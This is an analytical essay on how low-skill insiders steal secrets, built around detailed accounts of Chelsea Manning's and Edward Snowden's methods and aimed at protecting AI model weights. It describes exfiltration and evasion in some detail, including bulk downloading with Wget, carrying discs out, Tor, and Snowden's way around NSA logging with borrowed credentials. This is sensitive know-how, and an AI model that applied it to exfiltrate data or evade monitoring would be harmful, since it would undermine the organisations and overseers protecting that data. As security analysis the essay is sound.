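# Low-skill insiders and the theft of secrets: Manning, Snowden, the Google engineer Linwei Ding, and the protection of AI model weights

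## What do access and skill each contribute to a theft of secrets?

A stranger can break into an organisation and steal its secrets, or someone who works there can carry them out. Security specialists call the danger from an organisation's own people the insider threat. In three well-known cases, Chelsea Manning copied US military and diplomatic records, Edward Snowden removed documents from the National Security Agency (NSA), and Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, copied files on AI chips and infrastructure. All three began with access that a stranger would have had to gain. How much technical skill they also needed is a separate question.

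An insider is a person whose job or contract gives them legitimate access to an organisation's premises, systems or information. Access means what a person can reach before doing anything illicit, such as the rooms their badge opens and the folders their account can read. Skill means the technical ability to get past barriers without permission. A night cleaner may have plenty of access but no skill, while a hacker on another continent may have plenty of skill but no access. Exfiltration means moving data out of its owner's control, whether over a network, on a memory stick or on paper.

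### Model weights as a target

An AI company's most valuable secret is probably a set of model weights, the numbers that encode what an AI model can do. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Developers produce the weights by training the model, which means running huge quantities of data through it on specialised chips and adjusting the numbers as they go.

Using a stolen model therefore costs far less than developing one. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It compares these with an estimate of less than half a cent for the computing needed to run such a model over a thousand tokens, or about 750 words. Both models are long out of date, but the figures illustrate the imbalance between an owner, who pays for the data, chips and research, and a thief,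 who pays only to run the model. A thief also needs the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, though RAND thinks an attacker might infer it from the weights. A stolen copy also runs without the restrictions and monitoring that the developer puts around its own service.

The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, so an unauthorised copy is easier to notice or block than a stolen memo. Nobody can memorise the weights the way an engineer can memorise an architecture.

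eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reported that in September 2026 US agencies accused six China-based AI firms of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on a large scale. The firms allegedly used distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. Distillation produces an imitation and requires no copy of the weights, so the warning is evidence that the firms want the capabilities the weights hold, but not that they have tried to steal the weights.

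### Who counts as an insider

Specialists have never agreed on a definition of an insider, and the one given above is one of many. *A Risk Management Approach to the "Insider Threat"* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2010) collects five from earlier work. One covers anybody with authority to use the computers, another covers anybody operating inside the security perimeter, and a third requires full control of some of the machines or possession of the cryptographic keys. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, lists three definitions of *insider*. One requires that a person misuse their authorised access, while under the other two, having that access is enough.

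Whether former staff count as insiders is also disputed. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, includes anyone who "has or had" authorised access or knowledge, which covers people who left years ago. Some practitioners would now extend the term beyond people. SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) reports that when CISA revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026, Rex Booth, the security chief of the software company SailPoint, argued that the category includes AI agents and machine accounts working inside a company. CISA's guide does not count them as insiders.

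In *Defining the Insider Threat*, Bishop and Gates define an insider by access to a particular resource, which makes being an insider a matter of degree. A janitor who empties the bins is an insider with respect to printed documents in the office but not source code, while the reverse is true of two employees who work from home. People can't always be ranked as greater or lesser insiders overall, since Alice may have more access than Bob to one resource and less to another.

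In their later paper, Bishop and colleagues concluded that defenders should focus on what access a person has and not worry about the label. They also explained why ordinary security controls give so little protection against a person who already has access. A hospital may permit Mary to read patient records to compile statistics, but its computer can enforce only the cruder rule that the account "mary" may read patient records. If Mary reads them to sell them, she breaks the hospital's policy and the computer does not stop her, because software cannot check her purpose.

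The same paper formally defines an insider as anyone whose rights differ between one level of policy and another, for instance between what the organisation intends and what the system allows. This definition is too broad here because software flaws also create such differences, so a stranger who exploits one can count as an insider. If access includes whatever a hacker has seized, we can't separate what skill contributed from what access did. *We Have Met the Enemy and He Is Us* (Bishop, Engle and colleagues, 2008) draws a more useful distinction between abusing access that the organisation granted and using that access to gain further access that it withheld. Only the second requires getting past a barrier.

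### A theft in five steps

A thief of digital secrets has to get onto the network, gain permission to read the material, find it, copy it, and take it out unnoticed. These steps correspond fairly well to entries in ATT&CK, a widely known catalogue in which the American organisation MITRE sorts attackers' behaviour by immediate goal.

| Step | Nearest goals in MITRE's catalogue | Where an employee with permission to read the material starts |
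|---|---|---|
| Get onto the network | Initial access | Done: the employer supplied an account |
| Gain permission | Credential access, privilege escalation | Done: the job requires it |
| Find the material | Discovery | Mostly done: the employee knows the project names and where files live |
| Copy it | Collection | Still to do |
| Take it out unnoticed | Exfiltration, stealth | Still to do |

If anything, the table understates how much more an outsider has to do than an employee. MITRE's catalogue has fifteen goals, and the table omits several that fall mainly on people working from a distance. These include scouting the target beforehand, keeping a foothold once inside, and communicating with the machines they have taken over, and an employee at a desk can skip most of them.

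Insiders differ in how many steps they can skip, as the access-based definition suggests. A salesperson at an AI company is on the network but may have no permission to read anything about training. That person still has three or four steps to complete and is in a position more like a hacker's than a project engineer's.

### A worked example

An illustrative calculation, using probabilities nobody has measured, shows how much the missing steps can matter. If a competent outsider must complete all five steps and has a 50% chance of succeeding at each, the chance of succeeding at all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

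An insider who is less skilled than the outsider might have only a 0.4 chance of success at each step, but has only two steps left, copying the material and removing it. The insider's chance of succeeding at both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, or 16%, about five times the outsider's.

To match the insider, the outsider would need a per-step probability of success of about 0.69, the fifth root of 0.16. Alternatively, the insider's per-step probability could fall to about 0.18 before the two were equal. But in this example, access makes up for lower skill only if it lets the insider skip enough steps. An insider at 0.4 with three steps left succeeds 6.4% of the time, still twice the outsider's rate. With four steps left, the insider's rate drops to 2.6%, below the outsider's.

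Multiplying the probabilities assumes that the steps are independent, so that success at one does not change the odds at the next. The product is also correct if each figure is the chance of passing a step given success at all the earlier ones, but those figures are unlikely to be the same at every step. Independence is doubtful because somebody able to defeat a company's first barrier is probably better than average at defeating its others. A single success might also get an outsider past several steps. Bishop and colleagues describe a programming flaw that gives an ordinary user the powers of a system administrator, and an outsider who found a flaw like that might gain permission, search freely and copy at will.

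In the extreme case, where the steps all succeed or all fail together, the outsider's overall chance is 0.5 and the insider's is 0.4, so the outsider's greater skill outweighs the insider's access. Dependence can also lower the odds of success, as when a noisy break-in alerts the defenders and makes every later step harder. Real thefts presumably lie somewhere between these cases, so the example supports the claim that removing steps helps, often a lot, but not the figure of five times.

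The comparison also gives the insider and the outsider one attempt each. RAND, whose study ranks attacking operations in five categories of capability, makes the same simplification when scoring how feasible each kind of attack is, but notes that the chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts. With the figures above, six separate tries would raise the outsider's chance to about 17%, just above the insider's. A hacking group may well get six tries, while an employee whom security catches stealing will rarely get a second. The 16% also applies only to an insider who decides to steal, and most people with access never do.

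### Four questions for judging skill

The amount or importance of what was stolen is a poor guide to the thief's skill, since a person with wide access can take a great deal by dragging a folder. Skill is better judged by whether the person defeated a technical barrier, built special tools, hid the copying, or needed outside help.

The clearest test of whether a theft took skill is whether the insider had to get past a barrier, though there are grey areas. In an example from Bishop and colleagues' 2008 paper, Xander finds a colleague's password on a note taped to her monitor. If he logs in with it, he goes beyond his own permissions but uses no technical skill. Exploiting a flaw in the login software would take skill. Similarly, running a standard download program unmodified shows less skill than writing one that evades the company's monitoring.

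It is harder to judge a thief's skill from concealment. Copying may go unnoticed because the thief disguised it well or because nobody was looking, in which case hiding it took no skill. Outside help can also make up for a lack of skill. CISA has a category of "collusive" threats, in which an insider works with an external group. The recruited insider may have no technical ability and simply follow instructions, while the group supplies the skill.

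All four questions are about the skill used in a theft, which may be less than the thief had. A highly trained administrator who copies files with an ordinary command would still get "no" on all four. Participants at a National Academies meeting on insider threats treated access, intent and technical ability as separate dimensions of a person.

The U.S. Secret Service's *Secret Service and CERT Coordination Center Release Comprehensive Report Analyzing Insider Threats*, from 2004, summarises 23 incidents at banks and other financial firms between 1996 and 2002. In 87% of these incidents the insiders used simple, legitimate commands, and in 78% they were authorised users with active accounts. Only 23% of the insiders held technical jobs.

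*Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, 2005) found a different pattern in sabotage. It examined 49 incidents, from the same years, in which the main aim was to do damage. Of the perpetrators, 59% were former employees or contractors, and fewer than half had authorised access at the time of the attack. Most broke into accounts, created secret ones or used shared ones, and some used fairly sophisticated attack tools. The saboteurs may have turned to skill because their access had run out, but most had held technical posts and so also had more skill to turn to. The two studies cannot separate these explanations.

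Neither study focuses on the theft of secrets. The bank cases were mostly about money, and Keeney and colleagues excluded incidents whose main motive was theft. Larger collections exist, but they leave out insiders who hid their copying well enough never to face a court. For example, the Carnegie Mellon University collection that Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021) describe holds over 3,000 incidents, all of which ended in a criminal conviction or a finding of liability.

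## How did Chelsea Manning copy military and diplomatic records?

Chelsea Manning was also convicted, and the proceedings produced an unusually detailed account of how she took the records. Much of it comes from the statement she read to a military court while pleading guilty to some of the charges, *US v Pfc. Manning, Pfc. Manning’s Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (Manning, 2013). A defendant has reasons to tell the story favourably, so it helps to compare her account with the findings in the U.S. Army Court of Criminal Appeals' *United States v. Manning* (2018). FindLaw has the full opinion under the title *United States, Appellee v. Private First Class Bradley E. Manning*, which uses her name at the time of her trial.

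Manning enlisted in October 2007, trained as an intelligence analyst, and deployed to Forward Operating Base Hammer in Iraq two years later. The U.S. Army's *Charge Sheet* (2011) lists her as a private first class, the third-lowest enlisted grade, on $1,950 a month. Her job was to combine reports from many sources into maps, charts and assessments for her brigade's commanders. The appeal court called her an excellent analyst for her rank and experience. It also noted that she had signed two non-disclosure agreements and, during training, had made a slide show warning against posting secrets on the internet.

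### A secret network with half a million users

Manning worked on the Secret Internet Protocol Router Network, or SIPRNet, which the Pentagon created in the mid-1990s as a kind of private internet for secret information. It had web pages and search engines like the public internet but was not connected to it. According to the Senate testimony of two Pentagon officials, *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), SIPRNet linked about 2,000 military locations and had between 400,000 and 500,000 Defense Department users, all with a "secret" clearance. The owner of each site on the network decided whether to protect it with a password, and anybody with an account could read the sites that had none.

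The military had wanted to share intelligence more widely since the Gulf War of 1991, when little useful information reached commanders in the field. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, gave this history in the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD News Briefing with Secretary Gates and Adm. Mullen from the Pentagon* (July 2010). The effort grew much stronger after the attacks of September 2001. Many in Washington believed that government agencies might have prevented the attacks by pooling what they knew, and Congress passed several laws to make them share.

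In 2005 the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence agreed to pay for Net-Centric Diplomacy, a new database of diplomatic cables, the confidential reports that embassies send to Washington. The State Department connected it to SIPRNet the next year, so an Army analyst in Iraq could read the cables. Few diplomats had heard of the database, according to *WikiLeaks cable dump reveals flaws of State Department's information-sharing tool* (Warrick, 2010), a Washington Post article excerpted by beSpacific.

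Nobody had restricted the cables to the people who needed them. Patrick Kennedy, a senior State Department official, argued before the Senate's homeland security committee in March 2011 that his department could not decide which private or lieutenant at 65 agencies should see each cable, so each agency had to control its own people's access (*Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks*, 2012). The Pentagon had not restricted access. Gates conceded at a second U.S. Department of Defense briefing, in November 2010, that a young officer at a forward post in Afghanistan had no reason to receive cables about nuclear arms talks.

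Kennedy testified that the database held some 250,000 cables, while the State Department had sent 2.4 million through other channels over the same period. The database left out the most restricted cables, since the department posted only those it had marked for wide distribution.

### From the database to a disc

The Army completed the first two of the five steps in a theft by giving Manning an account and permission to read the material, and it did much of the third. In late December 2009 a captain emailed the section's analysts a link to the cables and told them to use them in their work. On a shared drive, a colleague found a video of a helicopter attack, and Manning heard the office debate it. She came across other files while searching for material, and her superiors expected analysts to search as widely as possible.

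Manning began with the war reports, short entries that units filed after events such as a bombing or a firefight. She exported them a month at a time while she did other work, and each of the two databases took about a week. She then used WinRAR, a free compression program, to fit all the reports on a single rewritable disc.

For the larger sets of web documents, she used Wget, a free program that downloads files automatically. She downloaded it from the internet on an unclassified laptop, carried it on a disc to the secret network and saved it in her own folder there. The numbers below are the minimums in the charge sheet, and the dates are those Manning gave.

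| Records | Number | When Manning copied them | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq war reports | More than 380,000 | December 2009 to January 2010 | Monthly exports |
| Afghanistan war reports | More than 90,000 | December 2009 to January 2010 | Monthly exports |
| Assessments of Guantánamo detainees | More than 700 | 7 March 2010 | Wget, working through a list of links |
| State Department cables | More than 250,000 | 28 March to 9 April 2010 | Wget, running in the background |

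These four sets total more than 720,000 records. Manning also took the helicopter video, an Army report on WikiLeaks, files on an airstrike that killed Afghan civilians, and a few other documents. In May 2010 she copied about 74,000 military email addresses from an unclassified network, though prosecutors offered no evidence that she passed them on.

Wget mattered most for the cables. Someone saving one cable a minute for 14 hours a day would need almost ten months to save 250,000 of them, but Wget took 13 days. Manning could already read every cable it downloaded.

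Taking the records out of the building was simple. On 8 January 2010, Manning put the disc of war reports in her trouser pocket at the end of a shift, walked to her quarters, copied the files to her own laptop, and returned the disc when she next came to work. When she went on leave, she carried the files to the United States on a camera's memory card. On 3 February, while staying in Maryland, she used Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from, to send them to WikiLeaks, a website that published leaked documents. She also took later sets to her quarters on disc, but uploaded those from Iraq.

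The appeal court wrote that a corrupted file had kept Manning from sending WikiLeaks all the cables. Manning said the corrupted file was a small update she made in May, after uploading the main set. Her account is more plausible, since WikiLeaks did obtain about 250,000 cables.

### The rules and the practice

Written rules forbade much of this. To get her account, Manning had agreed to use the network only for authorised purposes and to put no unauthorised software on it. But analysts in her unit needed discs for their work because computers crashed in the heat and dust and the connection was slow. The Army had also trained her to keep backups. She labelled her discs of war reports and left them in the open in a conference room, where colleagues could use them.

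Manning claimed that these discs were ordinary backups and that she decided to leak them only later. The appeal court concluded that she already intended to send the records to WikiLeaks when she took the duplicates. Either way, a colleague watching her make the disc would have seen an analyst backing up her work. Bishop and colleagues illustrated this difficulty with the example of Mary's hospital records, where the computer could check Mary's permission but not her purpose.

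Discipline was also loose. In online chats before her arrest, Manning described soldiers watching films and music videos at their workstations and carrying unmarked discs in and out. The Pentagon had blocked memory sticks on the network but still allowed discs. Takai and Ferguson reported that two internal Pentagon reviews found that units in the field relied too much on removable media and that the military had little ability to spot unusual behaviour on its classified networks. According to O'Brien's *US v Pfc. Manning, Secretary of the Army 15-6*, the captain responsible for the brigade's information security testified that a general had sent him a letter about his failure to get the secure room properly certified.

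Thomas Ferguson, one of the two Pentagon officials, told the Senate committee that "we took a risk" so that troops could move information quickly. He also admitted that people had not followed existing security rules.

### How the Army found out

Manning was exposed by her own admission, not by an alarm or audit. On 20 May 2010 she began chatting online with Adrian Lamo, a computer hacker, and told him what she had done. Lamo reported her to the authorities five days later, and the Army detained her on 29 May. She had already lost access to the secure room on 8 May because of an altercation at work.

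By the time Manning started downloading the full set of cables on 28 March, the Army had missed clear public signs that secret documents were leaking. WikiLeaks had published a cable about Iceland in February, within hours of receiving it from Manning, and had posted the Army's own report about WikiLeaks on 15 March. Manning finished the download without interruption.

Gates said in July 2010 that the military would very probably have detected such downloading at a headquarters in the rear or in the United States. That looks optimistic, because Ferguson testified that the Pentagon's monitoring software covered only about 40% of the relevant systems in the United States at the time, and none in Iraq, where a patchwork of different systems made it hard to install. The cable database also had no features for detecting unauthorised downloads, according to Federal News Network's *State database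 flaws possibly linked to WikiLeaks* (2011). A stronger argument for Gates's view is that many agencies in the United States had long since closed the ports used to copy data onto removable media, so Manning might have found it harder to get the files out there.

### How much skill did it take?

One issue at Manning's trial was whether she had defeated a technical barrier. The judge convicted her of exceeding her authorised access under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. The defence objected that she had the right to read the cables. EFF, a digital rights group, supported her on appeal, arguing that breaking a written rule about software is not a crime under that law.

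The appeal court upheld the conviction because Manning had used Wget to bypass the State Department's web portal and contact the server directly. It rejected the argument that a limit on access has to be technical, and added that the case would have been different if she had clicked through the portal for each of the 75 cables in the charge. Under this ruling, a person can exceed authorised access by running a free program against the rules, so the conviction is weak evidence that Manning was skilled.

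There is better evidence that she tried to get past a real barrier. The appeal court found that in March 2010 she asked Julian Assange, the head of WikiLeaks, to help her bypass SIPRNet's security so that she could move around the network anonymously, which suggests she could not do it herself. The judge also convicted her of attempting to bypass security mechanisms. But her ordinary account already gave her access to the war reports, detainee files and cables, so she did not need to bypass security for most of the leak.

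Manning built no special tools. She used Wget and WinRAR, both free programs, and running Wget through a list of links takes only very basic scripting. She probably could have used more advanced methods. Before deploying, she had built a new version of her brigade's incident tracker, and in her free time she joined online discussions of networking, encryption and the Linux operating system.

Manning gave different accounts of whether she concealed the copying. She told Lamo that she would bring in a disc labelled as Lady Gaga's music, erase it and fill it with data. In court she described openly labelled discs. She may have done both at different times, but she also told Lamo that "i didnt even have to hide anything", which fits the weak monitoring. Tor and encryption hid her from people watching the internet connection but did not hide the copying.

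WikiLeaks gave Manning a place to send files and told her the detainee assessments would be useful. She denied that anyone there had pressured her. She copied the files alone, and apart from the attempted bypass, the only help she received was about what to take and where to send it.

### The verdict

The Army charged Manning with 22 offences, and the judge convicted her of 20, including theft of government property and six violations of the Espionage Act. On the most serious charge, aiding the enemy, prosecutors alleged that she had knowingly given it intelligence "through indirect means", by having the material published where the enemy could read it. The judge acquitted her of that charge and of one concerning an airstrike video.

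In August 2013 the judge sentenced Manning to 35 years in prison and a dishonourable discharge. President Barack Obama commuted the prison term in January 2017 to the time she had served plus 120 days, and she left prison that May. The commutation left her convictions in place, and the appeal court upheld them in 2018.

### Public interest or recklessness?

Manning told the court that she had hoped the war reports would start a public debate about the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. She said she tried the Washington Post and the New York Times before WikiLeaks, but a Post reporter did not seem to take her seriously and the Times never answered her message. After the sentencing, her lawyer read a statement in which Manning (2013) said she had made her decisions out of concern for her country and the world.

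Manning gave this explanation in court as a defendant, so it deserves some caution, but it is consistent with her chats with Lamo before her arrest. She told him that she could have sold the material to Russia or China, and that it belonged in the public domain. In her court statement, she also described feeling lonely in her unit and growing attached to her contact at WikiLeaks, which may have encouraged her to continue.

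Prosecutors could point to evidence that Manning knew the dangers. She had read the Army report on WikiLeaks, which warned that its publications could help insurgents and terrorists plan attacks, and she had searched government databases for material that WikiLeaks was asking for. The judge found that she had acted "wantonly" in causing intelligence to be published. This finding concerns recklessness and does not rule out a sincere motive. Manning believed that releasing the cables would embarrass the United States without damaging it, but she can't have read more than a small fraction of the 250,000 she copied.

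### The dispute over harm

Officials first described the harm as grave. Gates warned in July 2010 that releasing the Afghan documents had "potentially severe and dangerous" consequences on the battlefield. At the same briefing, Admiral Mike Mullen, the country's top military officer, suggested that WikiLeaks might already have blood on its hands, but he gave no example when a reporter asked whether anyone had been killed. That November, Secretary of State Hillary Clinton condemned the release of the cables as a danger to people's lives (Clinton 2010, *Remarks by Secretary of State Hillary Rodham Clinton to the Press*). The next day, Gates called talk of a foreign policy meltdown overwrought and judged the consequences "fairly modest".

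The most thorough assessment came from a Pentagon task force in June 2011, after more than 20 agencies had reviewed over 740,000 pages line by line. BuzzFeed News obtained the 107-page report in 2017 and summarised it as finding that the leaks had done no real harm to US interests, but the passages it quoted are narrower than that. The task force expected the Iraq material to have no direct personal impact on US leaders there, and the Afghan documents to have no significant "strategic impact" on US operations (as quoted in The Washington Times, 2017). But it thought the Afghan release could cause "serious damage" to informants and the Afghan population.

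BuzzFeed News published further papers in *Here Are The Never-Before-Seen US Government Damage Reports*. The task force had concluded that Afghans and Iraqis who cooperated with the United States faced increased risk. A military team that studied 111,000 leaked records about roadside bombs predicted that local people identified in the records would face more intimidation or assassination. Kennedy told the Senate committee that some foreign governments had become less willing to share information.

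So the leaks probably did little damage to the American war effort but increased the danger to people who had helped it. It is much harder to establish how many of those people were harmed, because the assessments describe risks and predictions, and the government blacked out more than half of the task force's main report. Prosecutors cited parts of that report at Manning's trial, but her lawyers never got to read it.

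## How did Edward Snowden take documents from the NSA?

Two years after Manning downloaded the diplomatic cables with Wget, Edward Snowden used the same free program to copy documents at the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications for the US government. Unlike Manning, who was an ordinary user of a secret network, Snowden helped run one. Journalists began publishing his documents in June 2013, starting with a court order showing that the NSA was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans.

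The fullest official account is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), much of which remains secret. The committee's staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, partly to avoid interfering with a future trial. They relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. Barton Gellman, one of four journalists who received archives from Snowden, attacked the review's summary in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report*. He disputed, for example, the committee's claim that Snowden never earned a high school equivalency diploma. Gellman had seen the test report and gave the diploma's number.

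The review's judgments of Snowden's character therefore call for caution. Its description of his methods is more reliable because it draws on the NSA's forensic work, though Snowden has never had the chance to challenge that work in court.

### What a system administrator can reach

A system administrator keeps an organisation's computers running by setting up accounts, installing updates, repairing faults and moving files between machines. An employer can limit an analyst to the folders on one subject, but it is harder to limit an administrator this way, because the person who repairs a server usually needs control over everything stored on it.

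Snowden called himself a "superuser" in an interview reported in Defense One's *Snowden* (2014). He said he had more access than almost any other official in the intelligence agencies, since even a director has to ask somebody to fetch a document. He probably exaggerated, because the NSA denied him some material, but he was right that a person's rank doesn't determine how much they can access.

Administrators also had more freedom to copy files. NSA policy barred typical workers from copying files to memory sticks, but according to The Register (2013), Snowden could get around this because he was an administrator. *How Snowden exploited NSA IT security gaps* (Nextgov, 2013) cites an intelligence official who told NBC News that Snowden was also authorized to move data between the NSA's closed network and outside computers. An administrator may therefore already be authorized to do some of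 the copying and removal that other insiders would have to find a way to do. The NSA later announced a two-person rule for administrators handling its most sensitive data.

### Two jobs in Hawaii

Snowden worked for the CIA from 2006 and joined Dell, an NSA contractor, in 2009. At the end of March 2012 he moved to Hawaii to work as a Dell systems administrator at an underground NSA site. His work there included moving large numbers of files between the servers staff used to share documents.

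The House Intelligence Committee dates Snowden's first mass download to 12 July 2012. Snowden later said that his "breaking point" came in March 2013, when James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, misled Congress about surveillance. By then Snowden had been downloading for eight months and had already contacted the journalist Glenn Greenwald and the filmmaker Laura Poitras. Clapper's testimony can't have prompted the theft, though it may have convinced Snowden to go through with the leak. The committee points to a quarrel he had with NSA managers over a faulty software update a few weeks before the first download. The evidence for that motive is weak, because it consists of little more than the order of events.

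In late March 2013 Snowden moved to Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that also worked for the NSA, to get access to more documents. His title there was "infrastructure analyst", though some early reports described him as an administrator. Dark Reading's *Snowden's Real Job* describes the work as finding new ways to hack into foreign networks, while the committee describes it as studying foreign networks and hackers to help defend American military systems.

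Snowden's new job let him read more secret files, but his new desk lacked the kind of workstation he had used to get files out. According to the committee, he drove 20 minutes back to his old desk after hours to remove them.

### How the documents left

Snowden's employers gave him an account, which was the first of the five steps in a theft, and his top-secret clearance took him through much of the second. In NPR's *Officials* (2013), two officials said that the documents he leaked had all been in a file-sharing area of the NSA's internal website, open to anyone with the right clearance. The agency had set up the area so that analysts could read and discuss one another's work, as part of the same push to share intelligence that had given Manning access to the cables. Snowden's job also helped him find especially sensitive documents, because one of his tasks was to move them from there to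 a safer place.

Snowden copied the documents with Wget and a similar program, DownThemAll, both of which were already on the NSA's networks for administrators to use. He gave them lists of web addresses and wrote simple scripts to collect pages that were numbered in order. The programs copied whatever was at each address, without selecting for documents about surveillance or privacy. The House Intelligence Committee says he then used his administrator's rights to search colleagues' personal network drives, which his work did not require.

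Snowden first gathered copies of the documents on his own network drive. A fellow administrator noticed how full it was and asked what he was doing, and Snowden gave an answer that fitted his duties. The transfers didn't set off any alarms, because moving large amounts of data was part of his job.

The committee has released much less about how Snowden moved the files to removable media. It says the NSA logged what users did on its conventional desktop computers and that he knew this. His own workstation was a hybrid, a desktop computer used mainly to display a virtual one, which left a gap in the agency's controls. Such machines were common in Hawaii at the time, so he needed no special approval to get one. The committee found no evidence that the NSA knew of the gap.

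The official who spoke to NBC News went too far in saying that nobody would have audited Snowden's activity because "at certain levels, you are the audit". The NSA kept enough records to reconstruct much of what he did, though it did so only after he had gone. On 15 May 2013 he asked Booz Allen for two weeks' medical leave, and four days later he flew to Hong Kong. The firm started looking for him on 3 June and reported him to the NSA on 5 June, the day the first story appeared.

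### Did he use colleagues' credentials?

Snowden may also have used other people's accounts. Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that he might have persuaded 20 to 25 colleagues to give him their logins and passwords by saying he needed them for his work (cited in ABC News, *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords*, 2014). In an online question session in January 2014, Snowden replied, "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of co-workers" (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2014).

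The NSA gave Congress a more specific account less than three weeks later. Bauman (2014), in *Congressional Notification*, wrote that a civilian employee had admitted to the FBI that he let Snowden use his digital certificate, a kind of electronic identity card. The certificate gave Snowden access to material that the employee knew the NSA had denied him. At Snowden's request, the employee also typed his password at Snowden's computer, and Snowden captured the password without the employee's knowledge. The employee did not know that Snowden planned a leak. He resigned in January 2014, after the NSA had revoked his clearance.

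The House committee says that Snowden asked several colleagues for credentials, and cites this memo and an NSA briefing. An unnamed NSA employee instead told Forbes that Snowden earned his wide access by impressing his superiors. But according to a passage quoted in Daring Fireball's *‘A Genius Among Geniuses’* (2013), Forbes had checked the employee's claims with Snowden through his lawyer, so the employee's account is not fully independent of Snowden.

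The memo is the best evidence because it describes a specific admission that helped end an employee's career. But the employee had a reason to say he had been tricked, and the public has only the NSA's summary of what he said. Snowden's remark about "an army" does not rule out one helpful colleague, but his denial that he stole any password contradicts the memo. Snowden probably used at least one colleague's credentials, though the figure of 20 to 25 comes from anonymous sources. It is also unclear how much this added to what he took. Braun (2014), in *NSA*, an Associated Press report, pointed out that the memo did not show how much he had collected before he had the password.

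### How many documents?

Counts of Snowden's documents differ by a factor of more than a thousand, largely because they count different things.

| Documents | What the figure counts | Who gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1,500 | Published or mentioned by the press by August 2016 | House Intelligence Committee |
| About 60,000 | Received by journalists | Two of the journalists |
| 200,000 | Given to journalists | US intelligence officials, 2014 |
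| About 1.5 million | Downloaded, or "removed" | US intelligence officials, 2014; House Intelligence Committee, 2016 |
| About 1.7 million | Accessed, or "touched" | US officials, 2013 to 2014 |

The NSA could better measure how many documents Snowden opened or saved to a network drive than how many he took out of the building or gave to others. Keith Alexander, its former director, said the agency had no accurate way to count what Snowden took, only "what he touched, what he may have downloaded". Freedom of the Press Foundation's *The Lie About Edward Snowden That Just Won't Die* quotes this alongside testimony from Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, that officials assumed he took everything he touched. That assumption is sensible for an agency preparing for the worst, but it doesn't show how many documents he took. The figure of 1.7 million documents spread anyway,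 and The Register (2015) traced it to talking points that officials had issued to politicians.

Snowden said he took far fewer documents, though nobody outside the NSA can check his account. He told the writer James Bamford that he had left digital clues to help investigators tell the documents he copied from those he had only touched, and that the NSA missed the clues (Techdirt's *Snowden Says He Purposely Left Clues For NSA* (2014) quotes the interview).

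The journalists' figure of 60,000 comes from Greenwald and Ewen MacAskill, according to Techdirt's *James Clapper Admits What Everyone's Been Saying For Months* (2014). In June 2014, officials revised their own estimate. They now thought Snowden had given journalists 200,000 documents and had "probably downloaded" up to 1.5 million more, according to Business Insider. Bamford, who had doubted the earlier figure, said in Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take* that 1.5 million probably "reflects reality". The House committee later stated as fact that Snowden "removed" more than 1.5 million documents, but the public version of its review includes too little of the evidence to show how many he took out of the building.

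Bulk downloading inflated the totals too. The 1.5 million figure excludes another 374,000 blank documents that he took from an Army message system. emptywheel's *One Fifth of Documents Edward Snowden Stole Were Blank* (2017) argued that these show he downloaded many things he never meant to leak, which must be right, since he had no reason to leak blank documents. The committee thought that even Snowden probably did not know everything he had.

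The NSA was unsure what the documents contained, as well as how many there were. Lonny Anderson, its chief technology officer, said that Snowden had accessed documents about programmes but not intercepted calls and emails (SBS's *Comment*). The following year, journalists analysed a collection of intercepted communications that Snowden had given them (Techdirt's *NSA Insisted Snowden Didn't Have Access To Actual Surveillance Data*, 2014).

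Snowden probably gave journalists between 60,000 and 200,000 documents and copied many more, perhaps 1.5 million. The number he carried out of the building is between the number he gave journalists and the number he copied, and the public evidence does not narrow that range much.

### Was he "low-skill"?

Officials have contradicted one another about Snowden's ability. Clapper told senators that Snowden was highly skilled and good at "staying below the radar", while an official told NPR, "He wasn't that clever." The colleague who spoke to Forbes called him a genius among geniuses. Calling him brilliant makes the NSA look less careless, and calling him mediocre makes him look less impressive, so his actions are a safer guide to his ability than these descriptions.

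Snowden didn't have to get past any technical barrier to take most of the documents. His clearance gave him access to the shared files, and his administrator's rights gave him access to his colleagues' drives, although he had no legitimate reason to read them. If the NSA's memo is accurate, he did get past a technical barrier by using the borrowed certificate and captured password. Capturing a password takes some technical knowledge, but he also needed a colleague to trust him enough to type it in.

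Snowden's tools were simple. He used Wget with a short script, which is about what Manning used. The House Intelligence Committee says that none of Snowden's methods for gathering information "required advanced computer skills".

The best evidence of Snowden's skill is how he hid his copying. He understood which activity the NSA logged and found a way around the logging that the agency had apparently missed. Yet his job gave him a legitimate reason to transfer large amounts of data, and the agency's internal defences were weak. A newspaper report reprinted in The Durango Herald contrasted the NSA's enormous barriers against foreign intruders with its "rudimentary protections" against insiders. Some of what looked like skill was knowledge of the network that he had gained by running it, which a better hacker from outside would have lacked.

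The public parts of the review show no sign that anyone outside the NSA helped him take the documents. The committee alleges that he has had contact with Russian intelligence since he arrived in Moscow, which he denies. Any such contact would have come after he took the files in Hawaii.

Snowden had more technical skill than the theft required. Gellman notes that Snowden was a Microsoft-certified engineer and that the CIA had trained him for six months to look after classified technology in embassies. The NSA's hacking unit offered him a job after he passed its entrance test. The committee says he had found the answers among the files he copied, and Gellman doubts that he needed them, so the offer is weak evidence about his skill either way.

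Snowden was moderately skilled, but the theft depended more on his privileged access than on his skill. Downloading the documents took little skill, though the operation as a whole took more.

### The same skill without an account

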